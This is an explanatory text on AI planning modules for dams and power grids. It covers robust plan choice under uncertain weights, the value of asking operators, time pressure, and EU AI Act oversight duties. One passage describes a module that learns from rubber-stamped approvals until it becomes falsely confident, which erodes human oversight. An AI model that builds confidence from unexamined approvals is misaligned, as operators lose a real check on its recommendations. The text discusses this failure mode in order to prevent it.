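Plan B is the best choice when the weight is uncertain. It is not the top-scoring plan at any single weight, but its score stays close to the best across the range. If the authority accepts 80 per cent of the best score, the module can run B without knowing the weight. If the range widens to between 0.3 and 0.7, B may score only 71 per cent of the best and no plan meets the 80 per cent threshold, so the module has to ask about the weight or hand over the decision.

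Chen and colleagues use the same measure to decide which plans to show. They look for a small set in which at least one plan is close to the best, whatever the weights. If the set can hold two plans, it would be A and C, because one of them is always best. A module that has to run a single plan should choose B instead, so designers need to be careful when copying the rule from one task to the other. An operator who may prefer balance should see B as well as A and C.

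Not everyone would accept this reason for choosing B. The standard advice in decision theory is to maximise the expected score. For a weighted sum, this amounts to using the average weight. If that is 0.5, plans A and C both beat B. A cautious authority can reply that it makes this choice once and has to live with the result. But the cautious rule has problems of its own:

- It gives an unlikely weight at the edge of the range as much influence as a likely one. With a range of 0.45 to 0.55, A and C come out ahead of B.
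- It depends on plans that nobody will run. If a safety floor of 50 rules out C, then A never falls below 96 per cent of the best remaining score, and the rule switches from B to A.
- Percentages depend on where the scale starts, which is arbitrary for a learned reward. It is safer to count the points lost. Over the range of 0.4 to 0.6, B loses at most 13 points, and A and C lose up to 15.

Asking the operator a question is worthwhile if the answer is likely to improve the outcome by more than the delay worsens it. Suppose the module assigns equal probability to weights of 0.4 and 0.6. If it picks A or C now, it has an even chance of losing 15 points, for an average loss of 7.5. If it first asks the operator to compare A with C, the answer indicates the right weight 62 per cent of the time under the Bradley-Terry model with $s = 30$, and the average loss drops to about 5.7. Asking therefore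 reduces the average loss by about 1.8 points, so the module should not ask if waiting for the answer would lose more than that.

Handing the decision to a person also takes time, and the person may not respond, so the authority has to choose a default in advance. Before a storm, releasing some water is usually a better default than waiting, because missing a chance to prevent a flood is worse than losing a moderate amount of water.

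### When there are only minutes

Grid operators may have less time to decide than reservoir operators, who often have hours. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) describes an assistant that suggests changes to a grid and leaves the final decision to the operator, who has between a few minutes and several hours to make it.

*Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020) gives an example in which an operator starts work at 7:00. Forecasts show a possible incident at about 9:00, with three available remedies. Another could happen at about 8:30, and the operator has only a couple of minutes to take the one action that would help prevent it. The program should show that action at once. For the later incident, there is still time to ask which of the three remedies the operator prefers, and the program should ask early. Leyli-abadi and colleagues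 describe an agent that takes a similar approach, warning operators ahead of time when it has little confidence in its own actions.

Operators under time pressure may also approve suggestions without examining them, and a preference module that learns from approvals can make this worse. Suppose the module again starts with equal probabilities for safety weights of 0.4 and 0.6, recommends plan A over plan C every day, and treats each approval as a comparison. After ten approvals, it will assign a probability of more than 99 per cent to the weight of 0.6, even if the operator never looked at plan C. The operator would then see plan A recommended with high confidence, based only on their own approvals.

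The module should therefore learn from an approval only if the operator has compared the alternatives. GridOptions presents evidence for and against several options, partly to discourage people from relying on it too much or too little. This is a sensible design, but nobody should assume it works without measuring its effect. One test would be to include a clearly inferior plan, such as D, among the suggestions during simulator training and count how often operators approve it.

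### The duty of human oversight

High-risk uses under the EU AI Act include safety components in the supply of water and electricity. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limitations, guard against relying on its output automatically, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

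These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in the National Law Review (July 2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date covers the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including critical infrastructure.

Whether the duty covers a planning tool depends on whether the tool counts as a safety component, which may be unclear for a program that only suggests plans a day ahead. Leyli-abadi and colleagues regard a full risk assessment of GridOptions as the first step towards compliance. The Act sets no minimum time for reviewing a suggestion, so a dam authority should set one and treat any decision that an operator cannot review in that time as automatic. For those decisions, the program should choose only from actions the authority has approved in advance.
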